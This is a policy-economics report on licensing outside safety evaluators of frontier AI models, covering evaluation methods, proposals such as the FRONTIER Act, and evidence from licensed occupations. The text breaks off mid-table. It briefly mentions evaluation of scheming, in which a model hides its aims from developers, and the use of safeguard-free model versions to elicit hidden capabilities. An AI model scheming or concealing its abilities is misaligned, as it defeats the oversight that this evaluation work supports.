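# Licensing the people who run safety evaluations of AI models: effects on quality, supply and price

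## Who evaluates frontier models, and what a licence is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually define these models by the computing power used to train them. Some may be able to help a user make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, so developers test them for such abilities before release. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. The person or organisation that runs one is an evaluator, or an outside evaluator if they are not part of the developer.

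A licence is permission from a public authority to do work that would be illegal without it. Safety evaluation of AI models developed without one, but several 2026 proposals would introduce a licence for at least some outside evaluators. Licensing might improve evaluations, reduce the number of people who do them, raise their price, or do all three. The effects depend largely on what evaluators do, how many there are, and what already keeps others out of the field.

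### The stages of an evaluation

An evaluator starts by asking who might do harm with the model, what that person lacks today, and how the model could supply it. For biological weapons, experts identify the steps at which most would-be attackers fail, and the evaluator builds tests around those steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, calls this a bottleneck assessment and gives questions about laboratory protocols as an example. The developer also sets a threshold, a level of ability above which it must add safeguards before going further.

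Evaluators then design the test, and they can easily measure the wrong thing. A quiz on pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology but very little of the ability to produce a weapon. "Capture the flag" exercises, in which the model searches for a hidden string of text on a computer system, may test puzzle-solving more than the ability to carry out real attacks. A test can also be too easy to show that a model is approaching the threshold, or too hard to detect a risk that already exists.

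The evaluator then has to get the model to show the most it can do, which is called elicitation. This takes prompts, software tools, extra training and repeated attempts. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because it refused, or because the evaluator set it up badly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safeguards on a released model can hide the most it can do. Evaluators get closer to seeing this by using a version of the model that does not refuse and by reading its written reasoning, which helps them tell a refusal from an inability.

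Scoring requires judgment. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find small but important problems, such as a minor change of wording that alters the result, a scoring method with a hidden bias, or a randomness setting that shifts the numbers. After scoring, the evaluator compares the result with the threshold. If the model has crossed it, testers then attack the safeguards and the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

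The last stage is the report. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, rating each feature from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 on the access and resources they had and 0.15 on how they were chosen and paid. Twelve of the 20 gave some detail of the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. Although the scores measure disclosure and not the quality of the testing, a reader of a typical report could not have judged whether the evaluators were qualified or independent. Possible remedies include a licence and, more cheaply, a duty to disclose.

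In a compliance audit, by contrast, the auditor checks a developer's conduct against a stated standard and may never interact with the model. One example is the audit in Illinois's SB 315, a bill the state legislature passed in 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 813* (2026), the Illinois auditor must report whether a large developer has substantially complied with the act, describe material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also list the staff who took part and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. An accountant would find most of this work familiar, and very little of it requires elicitation.

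The vocabulary is not settled. Staufer and colleagues use "audit" for a formalised evaluation of a model, while Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, use it for checks of a developer's governance, its security and the model itself. A law that licenses "auditors" could therefore cover model testers, compliance reviewers or both. This matters when designing an entry requirement, because an exam that identifies good reviewers of internal controls may give no indication of who can elicit a model's cyber skills.

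### Who does the work at the end of 2026

Developers' own teams do most of the evaluation of frontier models. In the process the Frontier Model Forum describes, internal staff test both capabilities and safeguards, and outsiders confirm the results, try other methods, or add expertise the developer lacks.

Among governments, the United Kingdom has the largest published capacity. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million per financial year. It also has priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion, and tests leading models before and after release. In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is nearly two years of funding at the present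 rate.

The American counterpart, a unit of the Commerce Department, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, 2026). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The same report says that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and that the administration recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Three of its senior officials were due to move to the White House, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (CNA, 2026), which relays a story by the news site The Information. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, according to *Federal AI security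 center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026).

The state of the American centre matters for licensing because one federal draft of June 2026 would have such a centre license the outside bodies that audit developers. Licensing requires staff to write the qualifications, examine applicants and discipline those who fall short. Stein and colleagues compared nine American auditing regimes in high-risk industries and concluded that public bodies may need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union. They call this a rough first estimate, and it assumes that the public body does much of the sensitive testing itself. Even if far fewer employees were needed, $10 million a year would not pay for them.

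Outside government, two non-profits stand out. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) builds sets of tasks that measure how well models can do AI research and other long pieces of work on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues aims that it hides from its developer or users. Commercial firms such as Irregular, which specialises in cyber security, do similar work under contract. The pool of evaluators is small. The Frontier Model Forum writes that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that people who combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology remain scarce. The Forum is a trade body for developers, who have an interest in how the outside market looks, but nothing in the more independent literature contradicts it on this point.

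Academics are the most scattered group. Many design tests, but few control the computing power and model access needed to run them on their own terms. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams which designed an evaluation without controlling its infrastructure achieved at most partial independence. They saw a similar division of labour among governments. In a 2025 joint exercise of the international network of AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. The published record shows no case of Kenya running a model.

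### The gates that already exist

Anyone may test a model that is on public sale, within the developer's terms of use. Any other access requires the developer's permission. Adan and colleagues note that developers choose who receives access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats.

Evaluators also have different levels of access to models. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect all of the model's internal activity and retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often have only black-box access, little technical information they can verify, and only days to do work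 that could use weeks. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, and even a fully qualified evaluator can miss a great deal in that time.

An evaluator with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns, and one given a version without safeguards could misuse it or let it leak. Developers therefore ask for non-disclosure agreements, restrict what evaluators can see and may screen people who need to be on site. The Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to show that they can protect sensitive material before receiving any. For a small organisation or a university group, these conditions are already a costly entry requirement, although no public authority imposes them.

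Judging how much a model could help with a nuclear or biological weapon can also require a government security clearance, because some of the necessary knowledge is classified. Staufer and colleagues cite an OpenAI system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) that listed classified information and restricted data as a limit on what the company itself had evaluated. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access, partly because the information is so sensitive.

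A licence would add to these gates and would not by itself remove any of them. A licensed evaluator without a clearance still could not read classified material, and one whom no developer invites would have nothing to test. If the law attached a right of access to the licence, however, licensing might let in people whom developers now keep out, and the number of working evaluators could even rise.

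### From a register to a licence

Governments and professions have several ways to identify who is fit to do a job, and these differ mainly in what happens to people who do not qualify.

| Control | Who grants it | Usual holder | May others do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A public authority, often for a fee and with little or no test of skill | Person or organisation | Yes, unless the law reserves the work for those on the list |
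| Certification | Usually a professional or training body | Person | Yes |
| Accreditation | A specialised body that assesses competence to test, inspect or certify | Organisation | Yes, unless a law or a customer insists on it |
| Licence | A public authority | Person or organisation | No |

The labels are misleading in practice because the same one can cover different rules. A register is little more than a directory unless it shuts unlisted evaluators out of the market, in which case it works as a light licence. The term "independent verification organization" (IVO) also has two meanings. Under the federal draft of June 2026, an IVO would hold a licence and audit developers' compliance. Under California's SB 813, as it stood that July, an IVO was an auditor that the state had designated as able to judge whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum, and ordinary auditors could keep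 working without the title. Some supporters of accreditation prefer it to any licence.

A licence can attach to a person or to an organisation. A personal licence covers one individual's knowledge and conduct, and it moves with the holder between employers. An organisation's licence covers its procedures, security, funding and mix of skills. An organisational licence seems to suit frontier evaluation better, because a biological test needs a biologist and someone who knows how to elicit a language model's capabilities, and these are rarely the same person. But an organisation can keep its licence after its best people leave. The Illinois bill offers a middle way, in which a named lead auditor signs for the result but no individual needs a licence.

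Most proposals do not choose clearly between individuals and organisations. California's bill defined an AI auditor as "a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit, or corporation" that conducts an audit on behalf of a third party, so a lone professor and a large accounting firm would qualify on the same terms.

A licence for independent assessors also excludes the developer's own evaluators, almost by definition, because they work for the developer. These internal teams do most of the testing, so the licence would leave most of the work unchanged. The law could instead license the activity, so that anyone who tests a frontier model for dangerous capabilities would need permission, inside the company or out. That would cover far more people, and it might slow the routine tests that developers run during training.

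Some evaluators also fall between the two groups. Developers hire outside specialists to design tests for internal use, which the Frontier Model Forum treats as a distinct function of outside assessors. A virologist on a two-month contract with a developer, for example, is not an employee and is not reviewing the developer's claims for anyone else. If the law requires such contractors to be licensed, developers may lose access to some of this rare expertise. If it exempts them, a developer could give sensitive work to contractors and use licensed evaluators only for the formal review.

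### Who has asked for a licence

The most detailed proposal from a developer is the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months of the law's enactment, each company would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would examine the models, read the unredacted risk report and publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer about the level of risk in four areas: biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

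The framework is tentative about licensing. It recommends "exploring a licensing system to qualify evaluators", alongside published standards, public or pooled funding, and help for new organisations. It lists a licence as one way an agency could judge whether an evaluator is good enough, along with set standards, a rating system and a case-by-case look at qualifications. It also suggests that highly rated evaluators could be randomly assigned to developers, to stop companies from shopping for the most lenient one, and allows that government evaluators might one day replace the private ones.

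Some of the framework's conditions apply to organisations and others to individuals. The evaluator must have no financial interest in the developer, and the people who conduct the review must have no major conflicts of interest. Evaluators would have to certify their independence to qualify or be licensed, and might have to wait before taking a job with a developer. Developers would still run their own tests, and Anthropic does not propose licensing the staff who run them.

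Anthropic would be among the companies under review, and it could benefit from a short list of approved evaluators it already knows. The text gives little reason to suspect that this is the aim, since it proposes funding to bring new evaluators into the field and would leave them largely free to publish criticism. However, a legislature might adopt the licence without the funding.

In the same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the federal draft with licensed IVOs, titled the Great American AI Act. Also in Congress, the FRONTIER Act would create a federal licence for assessors. In California, the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations asked for something close to a credential in a letter opposing another auditing bill, AB 1405, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. They wanted auditors to be professionals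 with "appropriate certification", bound by standards and answerable for misconduct, and called the present supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent".

The committee took this to mean that the main obstacle to audits is the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct them. That is a fair reading, but a sceptic could note that a company that wants to avoid an audit loses nothing by insisting on a credential that hardly anyone yet holds. A strict licence would delay any duty to undergo evaluation that depends on there being enough licensed evaluators.

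### Quality, supply and price

Quality means how accurately an evaluation measures what a model can do, and how fully and honestly the evaluator reports the results. An evaluation can miss a dangerous ability that the model has (a false negative) or report one that it lacks (a false positive). Skill reduces both errors, but so do time and access to the model, which passing an exam does not provide. Independence also matters, because an evaluator who hopes for another contract may understate a danger. Nobody can observe quality directly until something goes wrong, so people must judge it by indirect signs, such as whether a second team gets the same result or whether an inspection of the finished work finds errors.

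Supply is the amount of competent evaluation available when a developer needs it. It depends on how many people and organisations may legally do the work and how many hours they can give in the days or weeks before a release. A count of licence holders can overstate supply if many of them lack access or clearance. It can also understate how much a model is tested, because most testing happens inside the developer.

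Price is what an evaluation of a given depth costs whoever pays for it. This includes the evaluator's fee, the time the developer's staff spend supporting the work, and any delay to the release. Exams, licence fees and secure facilities add to the price by raising the evaluator's own costs. The developer, a fund shared by several developers, or the taxpayer may pay. Any comparison of prices has to hold depth fixed. If evaluators charge twice as much because they now spend a month on a model instead of a week, the price for a given depth may have fallen.

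## How a licence changes quality, supply and price

The economic argument for licensing is that buyers often cannot judge the quality of skilled work, and the argument against it is that a licence reduces the number of people who may do the work and raises what they can charge. Economists developed both arguments mostly for individuals, such as doctors and teachers, so some of the conclusions need adjusting for organisations.

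### When buyers cannot see quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. Buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so both sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw theirs too.

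Akerlof's arithmetic shows that this can stop trade entirely. Suppose that the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and that a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every sale could then benefit both sides. But at a price of 1, only people whose cars have a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, and a car of that quality is worth only 0.75 to a buyer. At any price p, the average quality is p/2 and buyers will pay only three-quarters of p, so nobody trades.

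The quality of an evaluation is hidden in much the same way. If one team spends a month on elicitation and another runs a standard set of questions in two days, both can report that they found no dangerous ability. If customers pay both teams the same fee, the careful team loses money and will eventually cut corners or leave the market.

Unlike the buyer of a bad car, who suffers for it, a developer that buys a careless evaluation may be content with the clean report it gets. Most of the people a missed danger would harm are not parties to the contract. Giving buyers better information would therefore solve less of the problem than it would in the car market.

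Akerlof listed several institutions that reduce uncertainty about quality. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers punish the seller by going elsewhere. Neither works well for dangerous-capability evaluations, because no evaluator could pay for the harm done by a biological weapon, and a careless team may keep its reputation for years before anyone discovers a danger it missed. He also listed licences, such as those of doctors, lawyers and barbers. He warned, however, that private institutions that arise to solve this problem can concentrate power, which has bad consequences of its own.

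### When a minimum standard helps

Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, asked whether a minimum standard would improve a market like Akerlof's. A standard removes the worst suppliers, so average quality rises and buyers will pay more. The higher price can draw back good suppliers who had left because they could not earn enough. But buyers have fewer suppliers to choose from, and those who would have been happy with a cheaper service lose that option.

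Leland found that a standard makes people better off overall in some markets but is not generally the best remedy. According to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist, the case for a standard is stronger when good quality is cheap to provide. In an evaluation, it is cheap to keep full logs, repeat a test with different wording, and state how many attempts the model had, but expensive to employ a virologist who also knows how to elicit a model's abilities. By Leland's reasoning, a minimum standard for record-keeping and disclosure is easier to justify than one that requires rare expertise on every team.

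Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that hidden quality causes problems in markets generally, but argued that this alone does not justify a standard. Some of Leland's conclusions fail if the best suppliers have the least to gain from other work, because a low price would then drive out the worst suppliers first. Frontier evaluation looks closer to Leland's case, because the people who are best at elicitation could take well-paid jobs with developers.

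Leland also showed that a profession which sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. Suppose the members make an entry exam slightly harder. Customers get better work, but they pay more and some go without. For society as a whole, the extra money is mostly a transfer from customers to existing members, but the members count it as a benefit. They will therefore keep raising the standard even after customers lose more from higher prices and reduced supply than they gain from better work.

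Most of the people who could write a good licensing exam for frontier evaluation are future licence holders or developers' own staff, and both groups have a stake in how hard it is. Licence holders gain from a high standard that keeps out competitors, while developers, who would pay the fees, may prefer a low one that gives them more evaluators to choose from.

Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treated a licence as a rule that forces practitioners to invest in training. If customers cannot see how much training someone has had, practitioners who pay for more of it cannot charge more, so most will invest too little. Requiring everyone to train solves this. It may also reduce "moral hazard", the temptation to do poor work when nobody can check it, because well-trained people can do good work more easily.

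In Shapiro's analysis, customers who care a lot about quality benefit from a licence at the expense of those who care less. A developer whose model may be close to a threshold for biological weapons might gladly pay more for trained evaluators. A university that wants a quick outside check of a much weaker model would also pay the higher price, but for skill it does not need. A law can reduce this conflict by requiring the licence only for frontier models.

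### What an entry requirement cannot test

An exam can measure knowledge because knowledge lasts for a while. Someone who understands laboratory protocols in March will probably still understand them in September. But Friedman (1962) remarked in *Capitalism and Freedom* that an exam passed twenty or thirty years ago is little assurance of a doctor's quality now. Because AI evaluation changes fast, an exam on elicitation could go out of date within a year or two.

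An evaluator's effort varies from job to job. A candidate tries hard in the licensing exam because passing is valuable. A year later, the same person may have spent nine days testing a model without finding anything, and must decide whether to try another approach. The report will look much the same whether the model lacked the ability being tested or the evaluator stopped too early.

Candour is even harder to examine, because any candidate can correctly answer a question about whether to report bad news. It is tested when a client who might offer another contract disputes a finding, and whether that happens depends partly on who pays the evaluator.

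A licence can influence evaluators' effort and candour if a regulator can revoke it. Suppose an evaluator can save $100,000 by skimping on a test, and the licence is worth $1 million in future profits. Skimping is profitable unless the chance of being caught and losing the licence is above 10%. If nobody inspects finished work, that chance is close to zero, even if the entry exam was hard.

When licences are scarce, each is worth more, so its holder has more to lose from suspension. But a regulator with only five licensed evaluators and several models awaiting review may be unable to suspend an evaluator without delaying those reviews.

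According to Econlib, an online economics library, licensing agencies usually pursue unlicensed practitioners more eagerly than they discipline their own licence holders, and professionals are reluctant to report one another. Friedman similarly complained that American doctors rarely testified against colleagues in malpractice cases.

Some entry requirements, such as Anthropic's proposed ban on financial interests in the developer, remove a reason to be dishonest rather than test the applicant. Such rules especially suit a licence for organisations, since the organisation usually signs the contracts and receives the fees. A personal licence can forbid an evaluator from holding shares in a developer, but it does little about pressure from an employer that wants to keep a client.

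### Friedman's case against licensing

Friedman accepted that medicine had a stronger case for licensing than most occupations, but still concluded that governments should abolish the medical licence. He argued that members of an occupation care far more than any one customer about who may enter it, so they end up controlling the licensing. He cited the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, who found that three-quarters of American licensing boards consisted entirely of people licensed in the occupation.

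Friedman argued that the medical profession controlled entry through the schools. Almost every state gave licences only to graduates of approved schools, and the American Medical Association in effect decided which schools those were. He also noted that although many doctors fled Germany and Austria after Hitler came to power in 1933, the United States admitted the same number of foreign-trained doctors to practise in the next five years as in the previous five. He took this as evidence that the profession had tightened its requirements to keep numbers down.

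Friedman also objected to the usual practice of measuring quality by the average treatment given, because a licence can raise that average while leaving some people untreated. He compared this to judging a medical treatment only by its survivors. He also described a lawyers' meeting where a speaker asked whether it would be absurd to ban every car below the standard of a Cadillac. An audience member approved of the comparison and replied that the country could afford only "Cadillac lawyers".

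Friedman also thought licensing slowed the growth of knowledge, because it kept outsiders from trying new methods. This objection may apply more strongly to AI evaluation than to the medicine of his time, because evaluators are still working out how to elicit abilities from models. A licence tied to today's methods could exclude the people who would improve those methods.

If governments had to do anything, he preferred certification. Customers could switch to uncertified practitioners if certified ones became too few or too expensive, which would limit what the certified ones could charge. A law that requires developers to use a licensed evaluator removes that option.

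Friedman accepted one argument for licences as serious. An incompetent doctor might start an epidemic that harms people who never chose that doctor, and everyone might then agree to restrict the practice of medicine. The case is very similar when an evaluator fails to notice that a model can help make a dangerous pathogen. Friedman also generally trusted customers to learn which practitioners are good, because they live with the results. This applies less well to developers, who are the customers for safety evaluations but would bear only part of the harm.

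However, harm to outsiders does not justify forbidding all unlicensed evaluation. Unlike an incompetent doctor, who can spread a disease directly, an incompetent evaluator does harm mainly when someone relies on the report. If a developer must obtain a licensed evaluation anyway, an additional unlicensed one usually adds information. The case for a licence is therefore strongest for reports that regulators rely on and for work that requires access to a model without safeguards.

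### An invented example of supply and detection

An invented example illustrates Friedman's point about untreated patients. Twenty teams each carry out two evaluations a year, and twenty dangerous models need testing. The ten strong teams each detect a danger with probability 0.8, and the ten weak ones with probability 0.5.

Without a licence, the teams carry out 40 tests, so each model gets two. The average test has a 0.65 probability of detecting the danger and a 0.35 probability of missing it. If models get their teams at random and the teams' errors are independent, the probability that both tests miss is 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.12. The probability of detection is therefore about 0.88.

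Now suppose a licence excludes all ten weak teams. Three strong teams also stop, perhaps because they are university groups that cannot afford the fees or the secure premises. The remaining seven carry out 14 tests, each with a detection probability of 0.8. The average detection probability per test has risen from 0.65 to 0.8, but six models now get no test, so detection across the twenty models falls to 14 × 0.8 / 20, or 0.56. A regulator who looked only at finished tests would miss this fall and think the licence had succeeded.

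The strong teams would need to run about 30 tests to restore detection to 0.88. Ten models would get two tests each, with a detection probability of 0.96, and the other ten would get one each, with a probability of 0.8. Seven teams would each have to run more than four tests a year instead of two, without becoming less careful.

Even a licence that excluded only the weak teams would lower detection in this example. The ten strong teams could test each model once, with a detection probability of 0.8. Weak teams, as second testers, catch half of what the first team missed.

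That last result holds only if evaluators' errors are independent, and real evaluators may make many of the same errors. They may use the same public test questions, work under the same time limit, or receive a version of the model that refuses the same requests. In the extreme case, every strong team misses the same dangers, and the weak teams miss all of those and some others. A second test then helps only if it comes from a strong team and the first did not.

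| Who tests | Tests | Detection with independent errors | Detection with fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty teams | 40 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Ten strong teams | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Seven strong teams | 14 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Strong teams, doing extra work | 30 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

With fully shared errors, a licence that keeps all ten strong teams raises detection from 0.73 to 0.80. If three of them leave, detection still falls to 0.56. Extra tests cannot raise it above 0.80 because they repeat the same mistake. The true figures probably lie between the two columns. A licence could make errors more shared if everyone trains for the same exam and follows the same approved method.

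The example also leaves out several things. A regulator could direct the 14 tests to the most capable models, and if the other six posed little danger, leaving them untested would matter less. It could also pair each weak team with a strong one, which would raise detection from 0.88 to 0.90 when no licence is required. More tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a danger in a safe model, the chance that at least one of two independent tests does so is almost 10%.

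The teams in the example are organisations. A personal licence would have somewhat different effects, because the best people in a weak team could qualify and move to a strong one. Strong teams might also keep using unlicensed staff under supervision, if the law allowed it. But if every team member needed a licence, the lack of one licensed specialist could stop an evaluation.

### How much the price rises

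The price depends on how evaluators and their customers react. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the amount of work on offer grows when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall. When a licence removes some of the supply, the price rises until the extra work it brings out and the purchases it discourages have together closed the gap. This gives a simple rule:

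percentage rise in price = percentage of supply lost / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose a licence removes 30% of the supply of evaluations, the supply elasticity is 0.5 and the demand elasticity is 0.1. The price rises by 30 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 50%. The higher price restores supply equal to 25% of the original amount, so customers buy 5% fewer evaluations than before.

The rule is approximate and works best for small changes. If both elasticities stay the same at every price, an exact calculation gives a rise of about 80% for the same loss. The fall from 40 tests to 14 in the earlier example is far too large for the rule to be reliable.

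The price rises less when customers can refuse to buy. If the elasticity of demand were 1 instead of 0.1, the price would rise by only 20%, and customers would buy 20% fewer evaluations. A legal duty to have an audit makes the price rise more, because developers cannot go without an audit when the price goes up. If demand did not respond to price at all, the price would rise by 60% and the number of evaluations would stay the same.

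A new duty may also increase the number of evaluations that developers need, which would add to the shortage. If demand grows by 20% at the old price while supply falls by 30%, the same rule gives a price rise of 50 / 0.6, or about 83%. Introducing the duty and the licence on the same day would therefore raise prices more than introducing either alone.

Training evaluators takes time, so supply may hardly respond in the first months. With a supply elasticity of only 0.1, a 30% loss would raise the price by 150%, although the approximation is very rough for so large a change. After several years of training and recruitment, the supply elasticity might be 2, and the same loss would raise the price by about 14%.

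Some of the extra money may pay for better work. In the earlier example, the average test's detection probability rose from 0.65 to 0.8, an increase of 23%. If the fee rose by 50%, the cost per unit of detection would rise by only about 22%, so a customer who cares about accuracy would be less worse off than one who looks only at the fee would expect.

The fixed costs of a licence for organisations burden small organisations most. In another invented example, a licence that costs $500,000 a year to maintain adds $250,000 to the cost of each evaluation for a group that does two a year, but only $25,000 for one that does twenty. Over time, this would favour a few large firms. More of the cost of a personal licence comes from training time, which a practitioner recovers over a whole career.

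### Measurements from licensed occupations

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) provides the broadest measurement. It uses survey data from 2015 to 2018 on more than 600,000 American workers in 483 occupations. Many occupations need a licence in only some states. Dispensing opticians, for example, need one in 21 of the 50 states. Kleiner and Soltas compared the share of licensed workers in each occupation and state with the share in the same occupation in other states and in other occupations in the same state. This removes differences that affect a whole state or a whole occupation.

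Kleiner and Soltas estimated that moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raises hourly wages by 15%, raises hours per worker by 3% and reduces employment by 29%. The wage result held up well in their checks, but the employment result was less stable. The estimated fall in employment was about 25% with a different statistical method or another survey, and about 19% when they compared only states in the same region. When they compared only similar occupations within a state, it was about 8% and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They also thought that errors in how people report their licences had probably inflated their estimates modestly.

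The time and expense of getting a licence help to explain the fall in employment. Licensing delayed people's entry into an occupation by about 1.1 years, and employment of people aged 25 or younger fell by 48%. Employment fell by 51% among the demographic groups that change occupation most often, but licensing had almost no effect on the groups that change least. Someone who expects to stay for only a few years has little time to recover the cost of a licence. In AI evaluation, a licence would discourage researchers who might spend a year or two testing models between other jobs.

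Kleiner and Soltas measured quality indirectly, through how much customers are willing to pay. They estimated that a licence raises this amount by about 80% of the rise in price. After including the costs to workers, they found that licensing reduced the total value of an occupation to workers and consumers by about 12%. Workers bore about 70% of that loss, since higher wages covered only about 60% of the cost of the required training.

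The estimates apply to occupations that some states license and others don't, and exclude those that every state licenses, such as medicine and law. Kleiner and Soltas found signs that customers value licences more in occupations where licensing is more common, and calculated that licensing probably does more good than harm in the universally licensed ones. They also assumed that only the customer benefits from quality, but acknowledged that this could be wrong for work such as construction, where an accident may injure a passer-by. Most of the benefit of frontier evaluation goes to people other than the developer, so the developer's willingness to pay would be a very poor measure of quality.

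Their results also indicate how easily customers can do without a service. Total hours fell by about 26% when wages rose by 15%. If the licence only restricted supply, this implies a demand elasticity of about 1.7. Developers legally required to obtain an evaluation would be far less able to cut back, so a similar barrier to entry would raise the price more and reduce purchases less.

In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) found that customers on a large American platform for home improvement services responded more to reviews than to a verified licence. The platform checked professionals' licences and displayed the result, but the timing of the display varied. The researchers could therefore use records of individual transactions to compare customers' choices before and after it appeared. According to the trade publication JLC, the data covered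 more than a million requests from 2015 across hundreds of kinds of work.

The researchers also found that states with stricter rules had less competition and higher prices than states with looser ones, but customers were no more satisfied. The 2020 working-paper version measured satisfaction by review ratings and by whether customers used the platform again. These measures are reasonable for a paint job, but a customer may give five stars to an electrician whose wiring will cause a fire ten years later. The study therefore gives good evidence about price and visible quality, but much weaker evidence about hidden dangers. Evaluators of AI models don't have anything like a million customer reviews, and the most important part of their work is hidden.

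In the 1960s, American states began requiring prospective teachers to pass tests of basic skills and subject knowledge, and about 41 states did so by 1999, according to Angrist and Guryan (2007). An earlier version of their paper, *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (2003), used a national survey of schools and teachers to estimate how these requirements affected pay and teachers' educational backgrounds. Testing raised wages by 3% to 5% with no observable effect on quality, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

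Angrist and Guryan's explanation is relevant to any entry exam. A test sets a minimum for the skills it measures, but taking it requires time and money. That burden may deter strong candidates most, because they have other good options. The exam can therefore remove people from both ends of the range and leave the average unchanged. This would also explain the loss of three strong teams in the invented example, if those teams could earn more elsewhere. However, a teacher's educational background is only a rough guide to teaching ability, so the study could have missed an improvement in the classroom.

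### Why licensing midwives improved quality

The clearest evidence that a licence can improve quality comes from midwifery in the early twentieth century. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied midwife licensing laws that American states and municipalities introduced between 1900 and 1940. Because the laws arrived at different times in different places, the researchers could compare changes in deaths between places that required a licence and places that did not. They found that requiring a licence reduced maternal mortality by 7% to 8% and may also have slightly reduced infant mortality. An earlier version, *The Effect of Occupational Licensing on Consumer Welfare*, put the reduction in maternal mortality at 6% to 7%.

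Anderson and colleagues called this the strongest evidence to date that licensing can improve the health of consumers. It also partly addresses Friedman's objection about care that people never receive, because a comparison of deaths between places can capture harm to women who lost their midwife as well as benefits to those who kept one. But the mortality figure does not measure how many midwives stopped working or how much the others charged.

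One likely reason for the difference from teachers is that many midwives of the time had little or no formal training. Some of what they lacked, such as basic hygiene, was simple to teach and test. The earlier version of the study also found a possible fall in deaths from diarrhoea among children under two, which would fit this explanation, although the evidence for that fall is weaker. Most prospective teachers already had years of formal education, so a test of basic skills had less to add.

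Families also had few good ways to judge a midwife's skill. Most births went well even with poor care, and each family saw only a few births, so a midwife's reputation was an unreliable guide. People who hire someone to repair a kitchen, by contrast, can inspect much of the work and read reviews from hundreds of other customers.

The findings may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Anderson and colleagues counted deaths, while the studies of teachers and home repairs used educational background, customer ratings and repeat use, which could miss rare but serious failures. These studies' findings of no improvement are therefore less conclusive for an occupation in which such failures are the main concern.

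Like those of midwives, frontier evaluators' mistakes could be deadly, and customers can rarely see them. But there is no large group of untrained people now doing the work, and no settled body of simple knowledge that would prevent most of the mistakes. Evaluation is currently short of people with rare skills, and an exam would not create more of them. If a law required many developers to buy evaluations within a few months, new firms with little experience would have a reason to enter, and a basic test of competence could exclude the worst of them.

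## The FRONTIER Act's federal licence for assessors

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the organisations that assess the largest AI developers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to hold a federal licence. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue and revoke the licences.

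### Audits without a licence, assessments with one

The bill applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company's duties depend on its tier. To enter a tier, it must meet thresholds for both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
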